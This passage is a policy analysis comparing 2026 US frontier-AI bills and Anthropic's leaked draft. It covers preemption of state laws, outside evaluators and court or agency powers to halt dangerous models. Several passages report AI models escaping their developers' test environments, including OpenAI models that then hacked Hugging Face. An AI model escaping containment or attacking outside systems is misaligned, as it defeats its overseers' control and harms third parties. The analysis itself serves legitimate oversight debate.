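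The draft's other origins are better documented. Bullock found that parts of its transparency section came almost word for word from SB 53. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the draft's audit requirement built on Illinois's. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traced the text establishing CAISI to an earlier bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported some of the state laws, so the companies' ideas may have reached Congress indirectly.

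The July bill is closer to Anthropic's approach than the draft was, because it limits preemption to functions the federal law takes over and gives the government power to stop a model. It also resembles Ball's 2025 statute, which used the phrase "new substantive obligations" and a spending threshold of $1 billion over 36 months. The sponsors' summary credits neither Anthropic nor Ball.

### Did the July bill answer the critics?

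Bullock reversed his verdict, calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws and thought it would be hard to pass. The quotation comes from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise chosen by the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill. The collection is a poor guide to opinion as a whole, but several of the people it quotes had objected to the draft.

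Nathan Calvin of Encode called the revision "meaningfully better" but said some important issues remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, considered it the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought the bill worth pursuing, mainly because outside assessment would give the government some insight into what the labs were doing internally.

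Supporters of lighter regulation also liked parts of the bill. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors technological progress, praised it for regulating only a handful of companies. His colleague King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, liked that it relied on licensed verifiers and did not write detailed technical standards into law.

The bill's timing helped its sponsors. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Subramanyam called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill imperfect but necessary.

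ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) accepted that the sponsors had made progress but still did not endorse the bill.

The bill meets Bullock's largest objection. Its preemption clause comes close to the one-to-one exchange he had asked for, and it would not preempt most of the child safety, discrimination and privacy laws he had worried about. The emergency orders also let the government respond when a company ignores a verifier's most serious warnings, but not when it ignores lesser ones.

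The sponsors did less about his other concerns. They removed the whistleblower section instead of strengthening it, so employees in states without good whistleblower laws would gain no protection. They made preemption permanent, which increases the risk of freezing the rules on the three subjects it covers, although the under secretary could update the framework requirements. They left out the $100 million a year for CAISI, even though Bullock's first argument for a federal law was that Washington needed to start building expertise. The new under secretary could charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

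## Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026

Anthropic had been asking Congress for a law for more than a year before any of its own draft legislation became public. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Politico did not identify the lawmakers or report whether any planned to introduce the bill.

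The draft is 37 pages long and unfinished. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a copy that spread on LinkedIn three days after the leak. That copy was last edited on 29 September and does not name Anthropic. The findings section is empty, the penalty amounts are blank, and the drafters were still choosing a title. One option was the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety (AEGIS) Act. The clauses on evaluators, courts and state law were much more developed and drew most of the criticism.

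### Evaluators who certify themselves

Many of the draft's duties also appear in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Frontier developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports with new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold Anthropic proposed in June. It also includes a revenue test of $500 million.

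Independent evaluators would examine the developers and their models every 180 days. The evaluators would have to register with Commerce, but Hashim writes that the draft sets no standards or licensing requirements for them and lets them certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act is much stricter about who can assess the largest developers. Applicants for a licence must submit their test methods and their staff's qualifications, and the government must find that they are independent of the AI industry.

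Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bot Mutiny reported that TechCrunch doubted this would keep money from influencing the evaluation. The doubt seems justified, because an evaluator hoping for another contract in 180 days has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed. Bullock, who had raised the same concern about auditors in Illinois, expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

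Developers would also pay their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, so payment alone does not explain why critics preferred the House bill. A verifier under that bill can lose its licence for approving a model with inadequate safeguards, whereas evaluators under Anthropic's draft would not be licensed.

According to Hashim, the draft never allows the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the requirements stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing research institute, argued that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Hashim found this rigidity indefensible coming from Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

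An agency can also use its rulemaking power to weaken a law, which might worry a company that distrusts the current administration. But Congress could prevent that by letting Commerce add to the statute's requirements but not remove any.

Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. In a containment failure, a model escapes the environment its developer has confined it to, as OpenAI's models did in July before they hacked Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act requires a company's safety framework to explain how it protects its model weights, but does not list automated research among the framework's required contents. Anthropic's additions matter because these dangers can arise before a company releases a model.

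### How the government could block a model

The Commerce Department could seek to block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated research does not qualify, so the department could not seek to block a model merely because it was rapidly building better models.

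The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, uses the same two numbers for its emergency orders but covers more kinds of harm, including harm from chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that helped someone make nerve gas could therefore fall under the House bill but outside Anthropic's list.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had taken the thresholds directly from California law, in a reply to critics that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. But California's SB 53 uses the thresholds to determine which risks a company must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government can intervene. Under the draft, Commerce could not ask a court to block a model that threatened $900 million of damage.

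TechCrunch thought these risks were rather remote from the incidents then worrying the industry, in which AI agents had hacked or probed websites. Politico noted that none of the incidents reported so far appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) points out that a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms acceptable, and Cimino said companies would remain liable for them.

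To suspend a model under the draft, Commerce would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., with its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators.

Courts usually ask whether an agency's decision was reasonable, and they are especially reluctant to overrule its scientific predictions. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could set aside a final emergency order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Anthropic's draft would require the judge to decide independently whether, for example, a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen. The judge could hear expert witnesses but would not have to give special weight to the government's scientists.

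The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Judges normally weigh both harms before issuing an injunction, and one who had found an imminent threat to more than 50 people would be unlikely to ignore that threat. But by naming only the harm of blocking, the draft would help a developer's lawyers argue that Congress wanted that harm to count for more.

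If the judge granted the petition, the suspension would last an initial 45 days. The draft would also bar any other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

### One dangerous model under two bills

Suppose an outside evaluator discovers that a popular model already on sale gives detailed help with a lethal virus, and users can easily get around its safeguards.

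Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that considers a danger imminent must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. This emergency reporting duty does not apply if the evaluator considers the danger serious but not imminent.

Suppose Commerce hears on day 3, takes a week to gather its own evidence, and files its petition on day 10. If the judge grants the petition a week later, the model goes offline on day 17. The judge might act much faster, since federal courts can issue emergency orders within hours, but Commerce could not take the model offline while it waited, so customers could keep using it. If the judge refused, the model would stay on sale unless Commerce won an appeal or returned with a stronger case.

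The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act on a preliminary judgement, without a completed technical assessment. If there was no time to warn the company, the secretary could issue a provisional order on the day the evidence arrived. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it, according to the U.S. House text of the bill.

The company would have ten days to request a hearing. If it requested one on day 10, the secretary would have until day 40 to hold the hearing and decide. The secretary would also have to show the company all the information behind the order. The provisional order would expire by day 45 unless the secretary replaced it with a final one, which could keep the model offline for another 90 days.

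The company could then challenge the final order in the same Washington court as under Anthropic's draft. The judge would have to set a timetable within ten days, but the model would stay offline in the meantime unless the judge ruled otherwise. The secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of issuing each order.

If the evaluator was mistaken, however, or the secretary wanted to punish the company, the FRONTIER Act could keep a safe model offline for about six weeks before a judge examined the evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available unless the judge made the same mistake. Six weeks of lost sales could be very expensive, especially for a smaller developer, but that loss could be recovered, unlike the harm from an engineered pandemic.

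### State laws and state courts

Hashim writes that the draft treats state laws mostly the same way the FRONTIER Act does. It would displace state rules on the same three subjects (risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting) and leave other laws in place, such as those on children, privacy and consumer protection.

But Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Today, a state attorney general who thought a model endangered the public could ask a state court for an injunction, perhaps under public nuisance law. The case would be hard to win because the attorney general would have to apply old legal rules to a new kind of danger. Under the draft, a state judge could not suspend the model even if the evidence was overwhelming.

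Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. He appears to be right about state courts. Cimino said the text preserves liability under state common law, so victims could still sue for damages.

The preemption clause also fits poorly with what Anthropic had told the states. Its head of state and local government relations had told Politico that the company hoped states would keep passing stronger AI safety laws and so raise the standard nationwide. The draft would bar states from doing so on the three subjects at the center of their frontier laws.

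### Comparison with the June framework

Anthropic's spokesperson said in October that the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework. The bill and the framework overlap considerably, but the bill is weaker on several of the points that made the framework more demanding than a transparency law.

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | At least one per developer, who publishes a review; possible government ratings and random assignment | Evaluations every 180 days by evaluators who certify themselves |
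| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing reports, an unsuitable evaluator or a significant risk of catastrophe | An imminent risk above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold |
| Who could stop it | Several options, including agency orders with fast court review | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Updating the rules | Agency reviews the coverage criteria at least once a year | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or model safety |
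| Penalties | Scaled to global revenue | Amounts left blank |
| State law | Displaced only for functions covered by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Displaced on three subjects; state suspensions also barred |

Anthropic's framework offered lawmakers lighter and heavier enforcement options, so the company could fairly call a court petition one version of its plan. The draft is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's condition for preemption. It would displace state rules, even though it dropped the power to act against a company merely for skipping its evaluations or choosing a poor evaluator.

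The draft also lagged behind the company's public statements. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Cimino said those ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. That is a reasonable excuse for leaving them out, but it does not explain why Anthropic, having become more worried about the risks, would propose weaker checks than it had in June.

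### The June shutdown as a motive

Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought Anthropic was trying to protect itself from the government. Hashim wrote that a capricious administration had targeted the company. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

Anthropic had reason to worry because the Commerce Department had issued an export-control order on 12 June, three days after the company launched Fable 5 for general use. The order covered only foreign users, but Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. Politico attributed the decision to a "whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and company executives. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that the administration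 gave no public explanation.

Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. A company has few ways to challenge such an order in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk.

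This history would explain why the draft requires a judge's approval and bars other agencies from acting. It could also explain why the draft omits licences and rule-making powers, since an official could use the power to revoke an evaluator's licence or rewrite a safety standard against a disfavored company. The timing also fits this explanation. Two days before the June order, Anthropic had offered Congress the option of letting an agency restrict a model directly, but by the end of September its draft allowed restrictions only through a court.

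The same provisions would also save Anthropic money and trouble. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the provisions would suit a company doing that. Hashim thought business interests had outweighed safety. It is impossible to tell from the text which motive mattered more, because a company afraid of arbitrary officials and a company that wanted light regulation could both have written it.

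The draft might not prevent another order like the one in June, which weakens the self-protection theory. It bars agencies other than Commerce from suspending a model, but Commerce issued the June order. Cimino said the new court procedure "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". If he is right, Commerce could bypass the judge by calling the problem an export risk. Anthropic could argue that the procedure does replace the department's other ways of stopping a model. The FRONTIER Act might protect Anthropic better, because it rules out other federal orders based on the same risk.

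### The case for asking a judge first

Whatever Anthropic's motives, there are good reasons to involve a court. A judge does not answer to the commerce secretary and would have to hear the company's side before ordering a lasting suspension. The government would also need evidence that could hold up under cross-examination. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had only 90 minutes' notice in June.

A power to shut down models can do damage even if nobody uses it, because an official who can take a company's main product offline for six weeks could threaten to do so unless the company drops a lawsuit or changes its position on an unrelated policy. The threat is weaker if the official must first persuade a judge that the model could kill people. Mowshowitz, who thought the draft unacceptable, also took this risk seriously.

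Cimino compared the procedure to existing emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the labor secretary asks a federal court to stop work that puts employees in imminent danger. Mowshowitz replied that weighing costs against benefits makes sense for those ordinary dangers, but that a mistake with a frontier model could be permanent. He added that a court can grant a temporary order in a workplace case without first notifying the employer, so the comparison supports acting quickly and arguing afterwards.

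Mowshowitz's other objection is that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. If that evaluator missed the danger or played it down, Commerce would struggle to build the separate case the draft requires. A strict court is easier to defend if the government has its own scientists with access to the models.

Mowshowitz also wants quick court review, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears. He would let officials take a model offline first, under a formal procedure that the company could then challenge. Anthropic's June framework included a similar option, an immediate but temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

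That option seems better than either bill's procedure. The virus model in the example would go offline immediately, and if the period were a week, a wrongly accused company would get a court hearing far sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. Officials could still abuse the power for that week, but then they would have to defend their evidence to a judge. Congress could also tell the judge to weigh the harm from leaving the model available, which would answer Calvin's objection.

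### Anthropic's reply

The backlash came mostly from people who usually supported Anthropic's calls for regulation. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that Anthropic, long seen as promoting safety, was now on the defensive. Within days of the leak, Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told lawmakers the same.

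Cimino said that Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few of the congressional offices that had wanted to see what the June framework might look like as a bill, and that it did not include everything the company ultimately wanted. Mowshowitz replied that lawmakers treat a draft bill as what its author is asking for, and that a weak first draft from the company most associated with safety could also make stronger bills look extreme.

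Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He wanted the revised text to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. The first change would be substantial, because Illinois could then require better-qualified evaluators than federal law did. He also said that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that unclear cases should favor the states. But he noted that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any law that did not limit regulation at the state or federal level.

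He defended the general idea by pointing to nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, where federal law also displaces some state rules. Both involve much stronger federal control than Anthropic proposed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license a reactor before it operates, and the Food and Drug Administration generally must approve a high-risk device before a company can sell it. Under Anthropic's draft, states would lose powers even though no federal body had to approve a model before release. Mowshowitz similarly said the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Cimino named as the condition for preemption.

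Cimino was less willing to change the text on blocking models. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when needed, but he still wanted courts to apply a meaningful standard. He said it was "probably time" to reconsider the harm thresholds. Mowshowitz thought incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had strengthened the case for lowering them.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill by early December. On 30 November its chief executive released another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation. Principles can show lawmakers what the company wants, but they do not settle the wording on courts and state powers that caused the trouble in October.

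A week later, Amodei gave a different account of how the draft came about. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document. He also said the draft's preemption language was too broad. In October, the company's spokesperson had called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

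Amodei's account makes the draft look less like a deliberate retreat by Anthropic's leadership. But it also means that the company's chief executive had not read the draft when lawmakers received it, even though it contained detailed statutory language on when the government may stop a dangerous model. Amodei said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join its lobbying in Congress and the states in the coming months.

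## The FRONTIER Act after July 2026 and the new House proposals

In early September, the U.S. House record showed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral on 23 July. The committee does not appear to have held a markup, where it would amend the bill and vote on it, by early December. By then the bill's lead Democratic sponsor had rewritten it, and a rival House bill went further in several respects than anything Anthropic or OpenAI had drafted.

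Another of Obernolte's AI bills, which would put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, did get through a committee. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved it on 25 June. That was four weeks before the FRONTIER Act existed. The CAISI bill could supply some of the money that the FRONTIER Act left out.

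### The push for a vote after the Hugging Face hack

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which gave the FRONTIER Act's sponsors a reason to hurry. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, called for a September markup and new language on model containment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

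The July text would probably already have required OpenAI to report the escape within 72 hours. Containment rules could also set how secure a test environment has to be, which a reporting duty does not do.

On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a letter asking House leaders to respond urgently to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists ten signatories, seven Democrats and three Republicans. They include Obernolte, as well as Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who had rejected his and Trahan's draft in June.

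Lieu and Foushee were not necessarily endorsing the FRONTIER Act. The letter pointed to dozens of bipartisan AI bills that committees had already approved, and to others that were ready for committees to consider, the only group that could include the FRONTIER Act.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, criticized the June draft but supported the July bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan credited the group's feedback with improving the text and said Congress was in "a race against the clock".

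### Talks and a committee dispute in the Senate

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on Reuters' reporting. The bill would have created a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would have let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could have challenged those decisions in federal court. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

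A duty of care would require more of developers than a transparency law does. Even if a lab had followed its own framework, a court might find that the lab had not designed its model to prevent a catastrophe.

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final bill covered only those risks, it would not cover incidents like the Hugging Face hack.

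Cruz cancelled a committee markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said the committee might hold one, but the negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

Senators also disagreed about who should handle AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee, a panel the Senate sets up for a particular subject, and Cruz objected. AI affects commerce, defense and intelligence, so the panel could have brought together senators from several committees. It could also have taken attention and influence from the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. The Senate can create a select committee without the House or the president, but any law the panel recommended would still have to pass in the usual way.

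### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It still judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, partly because campaign groups favoring AI safety did well and industry groups did poorly.

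The most direct effect is on who sets the schedule. Thune will no longer be majority leader, and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. Democrats will chair both House committees that received the FRONTIER Act, Energy and Commerce (where Trahan sits) and Science (where Beyer sits).

The result also gave Democrats less reason to trade away state laws. While Republicans ran the House, a Democrat who wanted a vote on a frontier AI bill needed their cooperation, and many Republicans wanted preemption in return. After the election, House Democrats could expect to bring up a bill of their own. They would still need support from Republicans in the Senate and probably from the president.

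### Trahan's revised bill

On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan issued a section-by-section summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to her news release on Targeted News Service. The biggest change is that the revised bill sets a federal minimum, so states can keep stricter rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, the three subjects covered by the July bill's preemption clause.

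If New York shortened its incident deadline from 72 hours to 24, a developer could have argued under the July bill that federal law displaced the change. Under the revision, the developer would have to meet New York's deadline and also report to the federal government.

This answers much of ARI's criticism. ARI had objected that the July bill would preempt state laws immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to set up. With a federal minimum, state protections would stay in place even if federal implementation were slow. ARI had also worried that loose drafting might displace laws on AI that harms patients or consumers, and that the ban on state rules had no end date.

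Trahan also strengthened the outside checks. The revised bill guarantees evaluators access. Without it, they would have to trust a company about anything it chose not to show them. The bill also lets the government issue corrective orders backed by penalties. In July, the sponsors had left it to the under secretary to write rules on when a company must fix a weakness.

The corrective orders would matter most for dangers that are serious but not imminent. If a verifier found that users could bypass a model's safeguards with some effort, the July bill's emergency power might not apply, and the company could respond with a weak plan. The revision would let the government order the company to fix the problem and penalize it for refusing.

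The revised bill also creates an Office of AI Security and requires developers to report more kinds of incidents. The office would still depend on Congress for funding, as CAISI does.

Trahan may have lost her Republican partner over these changes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that she was still talking to Obernolte but that he was not formally on the new bill. It does not give his reason, but he had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, and the revision removed the part he had wanted most. Trahan also cannot rewrite H.R. 9925 alone. A committee would have to adopt her new text as an amendment, or she would have to introduce another bill.

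### The SAFE AI Act

On the day of Trahan's release, Beyer, Sara Jacobs (a California Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, and would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

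Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy liked that it left room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", an argument that may appeal to other Republicans who dislike federal preemption. Beyer said the sponsors were still collecting comments from experts and working with the relevant committees.

The outline had no statutory text, but the sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to their announcement on Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the frontier bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

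Government standards would remove the main weakness of the transparency proposals, which let each developer choose its own tests. Testing before internal deployment would also cover models that a company never plans to sell. But this requirement might not have covered the models that hacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still evaluating them when they escaped and could argue that it had not deployed them.

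The draft deals with that kind of accident in another way, by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would be one such third party.

The most novel provision would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into building frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Anthropic's leaked October draft included no such power, although Amodei had argued a month earlier that developers must slow down.

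This would give officials much more discretion than a requirement to publish does. An administration that wanted to punish a company could set tighter limits for it than for its rivals, and one that opposed regulation could set no limits. The sponsors promised due process, and the details of that process will matter more than they would in a transparency law.

Hashim and colleagues see timing as the draft's biggest problem. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, most of it would not apply until January 2029, the month the next presidential term begins. State laws would remain in force until then, including Illinois's requirement for yearly audits from 2028.

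### Schiff's licensing bill

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a third proposal, the MONITOR Act, around the same time. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a company can release a model unless the government intervenes.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff |
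| Republican sponsor in early December | None | Maloy | None |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators | Independent verification organizations |
| Control over releases | Government can block dangerous models | Models must meet federal standards; government can block them | Approval required before release |
| Stricter state laws | Kept | Kept | Kept |

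All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues call the bills' lack of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". It also departs from the Senate talks in September, which still assumed that a federal law would override state laws.

### The companies and the White House

The three bills leave OpenAI without the single national regime it asked for in June. In September it called for mandatory national rules, and in early December Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Anthropic's position is easier to reconcile with the new bills, because the company opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework. Neither company's general support for regulation commits it to any of the three bills, and the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth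 could seriously harm both.

The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies in June, Axios reported, but by December it was setting some itself. The SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to releases.

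President Trump's response to a bill is hard to predict. His administration has become more willing to oversee the most capable models, but he has also asked Congress to preempt state AI laws and issued an order in December 2025 aimed at challenging them in court. None of the three bills would preempt those laws.

### What a bill would need in 2027

If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them and the committees will start over. The House could pass a bill with Democratic votes alone, but in the Senate the sponsors would need enough Republicans to reach 60 votes.

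Some Republicans may be open to this. Representative Nathaniel Moran argued in Transformer's December series on the 2028 election that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. In the same series, Trahan told Democrats not to wait until 2028. But senators who want one national rule may insist on restoring preemption, and both chambers would have to agree on the wording.

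The bill would then need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which would require many more Republicans than ending debate in the Senate. Congress could make a veto harder for him to justify by attaching the bill to the annual defense bill. Republican leaders considered doing this with preemption in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final bill.

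## Whether the proposals aim to displace stricter state laws

A proposal's wording determines its legal effect, which may differ from what its drafters wanted. A federal law can displace a strict state law even if none of its drafters wanted that, and a company that wants to weaken state laws can end up with a clause that leaves them alone. Evidence of the drafters' aims has to come from outside the text, mainly from what they said, which state bills they supported and where they spent money.

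### Two state laws under fifteen texts

Suppose a state passes two laws after a federal law has taken effect. The first, an audit law, requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check how it manages catastrophic risk, and lets a state judge halt a model that poses such a risk. The second, a child-safety law, requires chatbot services to direct minors who mention suicide to a crisis line and to prevent sexual conversations with minors, but lets companies choose how to comply.

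The table separates the two parts of the audit law because several proposals would displace one but not the other. Some of the proposals are policy papers, so the table shows what they would displace if Congress copied their wording into a statute.

| Text | Yearly audits | Court power to halt a model | Child-safety law | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 | Fall for companies that take part | Falls for companies that take part | Stands | Relief from state rules on frontier model security |
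| Ten-year moratorium, May 2025 | Fall | Falls | Falls | No enforcement of laws regulating AI models or systems |
| Anthropic's outline, July 2025 | Stand | Stands | Stands | No preemption clause |
| Ball's draft, October 2025 | Unclear | Probably stands | Unclear | No new obligations in four areas, including disclosure and mental health |
| Trump's executive order, December 2025 | Stand | Stands | Stands | An order cannot cancel a state law, though the government can sue |
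| a16z's roadmap, December 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Stands | Congress leads on model development; states police harmful uses |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Fall | Unclear | Unclear | States lose power over AI development but keep general laws |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Fall | Falls | Stands | Covers "the same frontier safety risks"; leaves youth protection to states |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Fall for three years | Unclear | Unclear | Bars laws "specifically regulating" model development |
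| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Stands | Displaces only functions that a strong enough federal law takes over |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Fall | Probably stands | Stands | Covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports; exempts laws protecting minors |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | Fall | Falls | Stands | Same three subjects, plus a ban on state suspensions |
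| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Stand | Stands | Stands | Federal minimum |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Stand | Stands | Stands | Federal minimum |
| MONITOR Act, late 2026 | Stand | Stands | Stands | Keeps stricter state laws |

All five texts from OpenAI and Anthropic would leave the child-safety law in place. Both of OpenAI's texts and Anthropic's October draft would displace the audit requirement. The companies' proposals therefore threaten state rules on catastrophic risk much more than those on everyday harms.

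### Halting a model

Because state courts' power to halt a model addresses the same frontier risks as the proposed federal law, OpenAI's blueprint would probably remove it without giving it to anyone else. CAISI could only publish its findings and recommend changes. Anthropic's October draft would also take the power from state courts, but it would let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request.

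Under Anthropic's June framework, the state judge would probably lose the power to restrict dangerous models if Congress let a federal agency restrict them, because Congress would have taken over that function. If Congress only allowed the agency to seek fines, the judge would have a good argument for keeping the power, because the framework would require courts to resolve doubtful cases in the states' favor.

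The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) distinguishes between models before and after release, and preserves state laws on activities "occurring upon or after" deployment. A state judge could therefore probably order a company to withdraw a chatbot that is already on sale. Blocking a finished model before release would be harder, because the draft treats the decision whether a model is safe enough to deploy as part of development. Ordering the company to retrain the withdrawn chatbot would raise the same problem.

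The draft is less clear about what a state could do about models that a company uses only internally. In most of the draft, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but the preemption section's own definition requires only that the model be "available for use". A state could argue that a company deploys a model as soon as its own researchers start using it, and that state law applies from then on.

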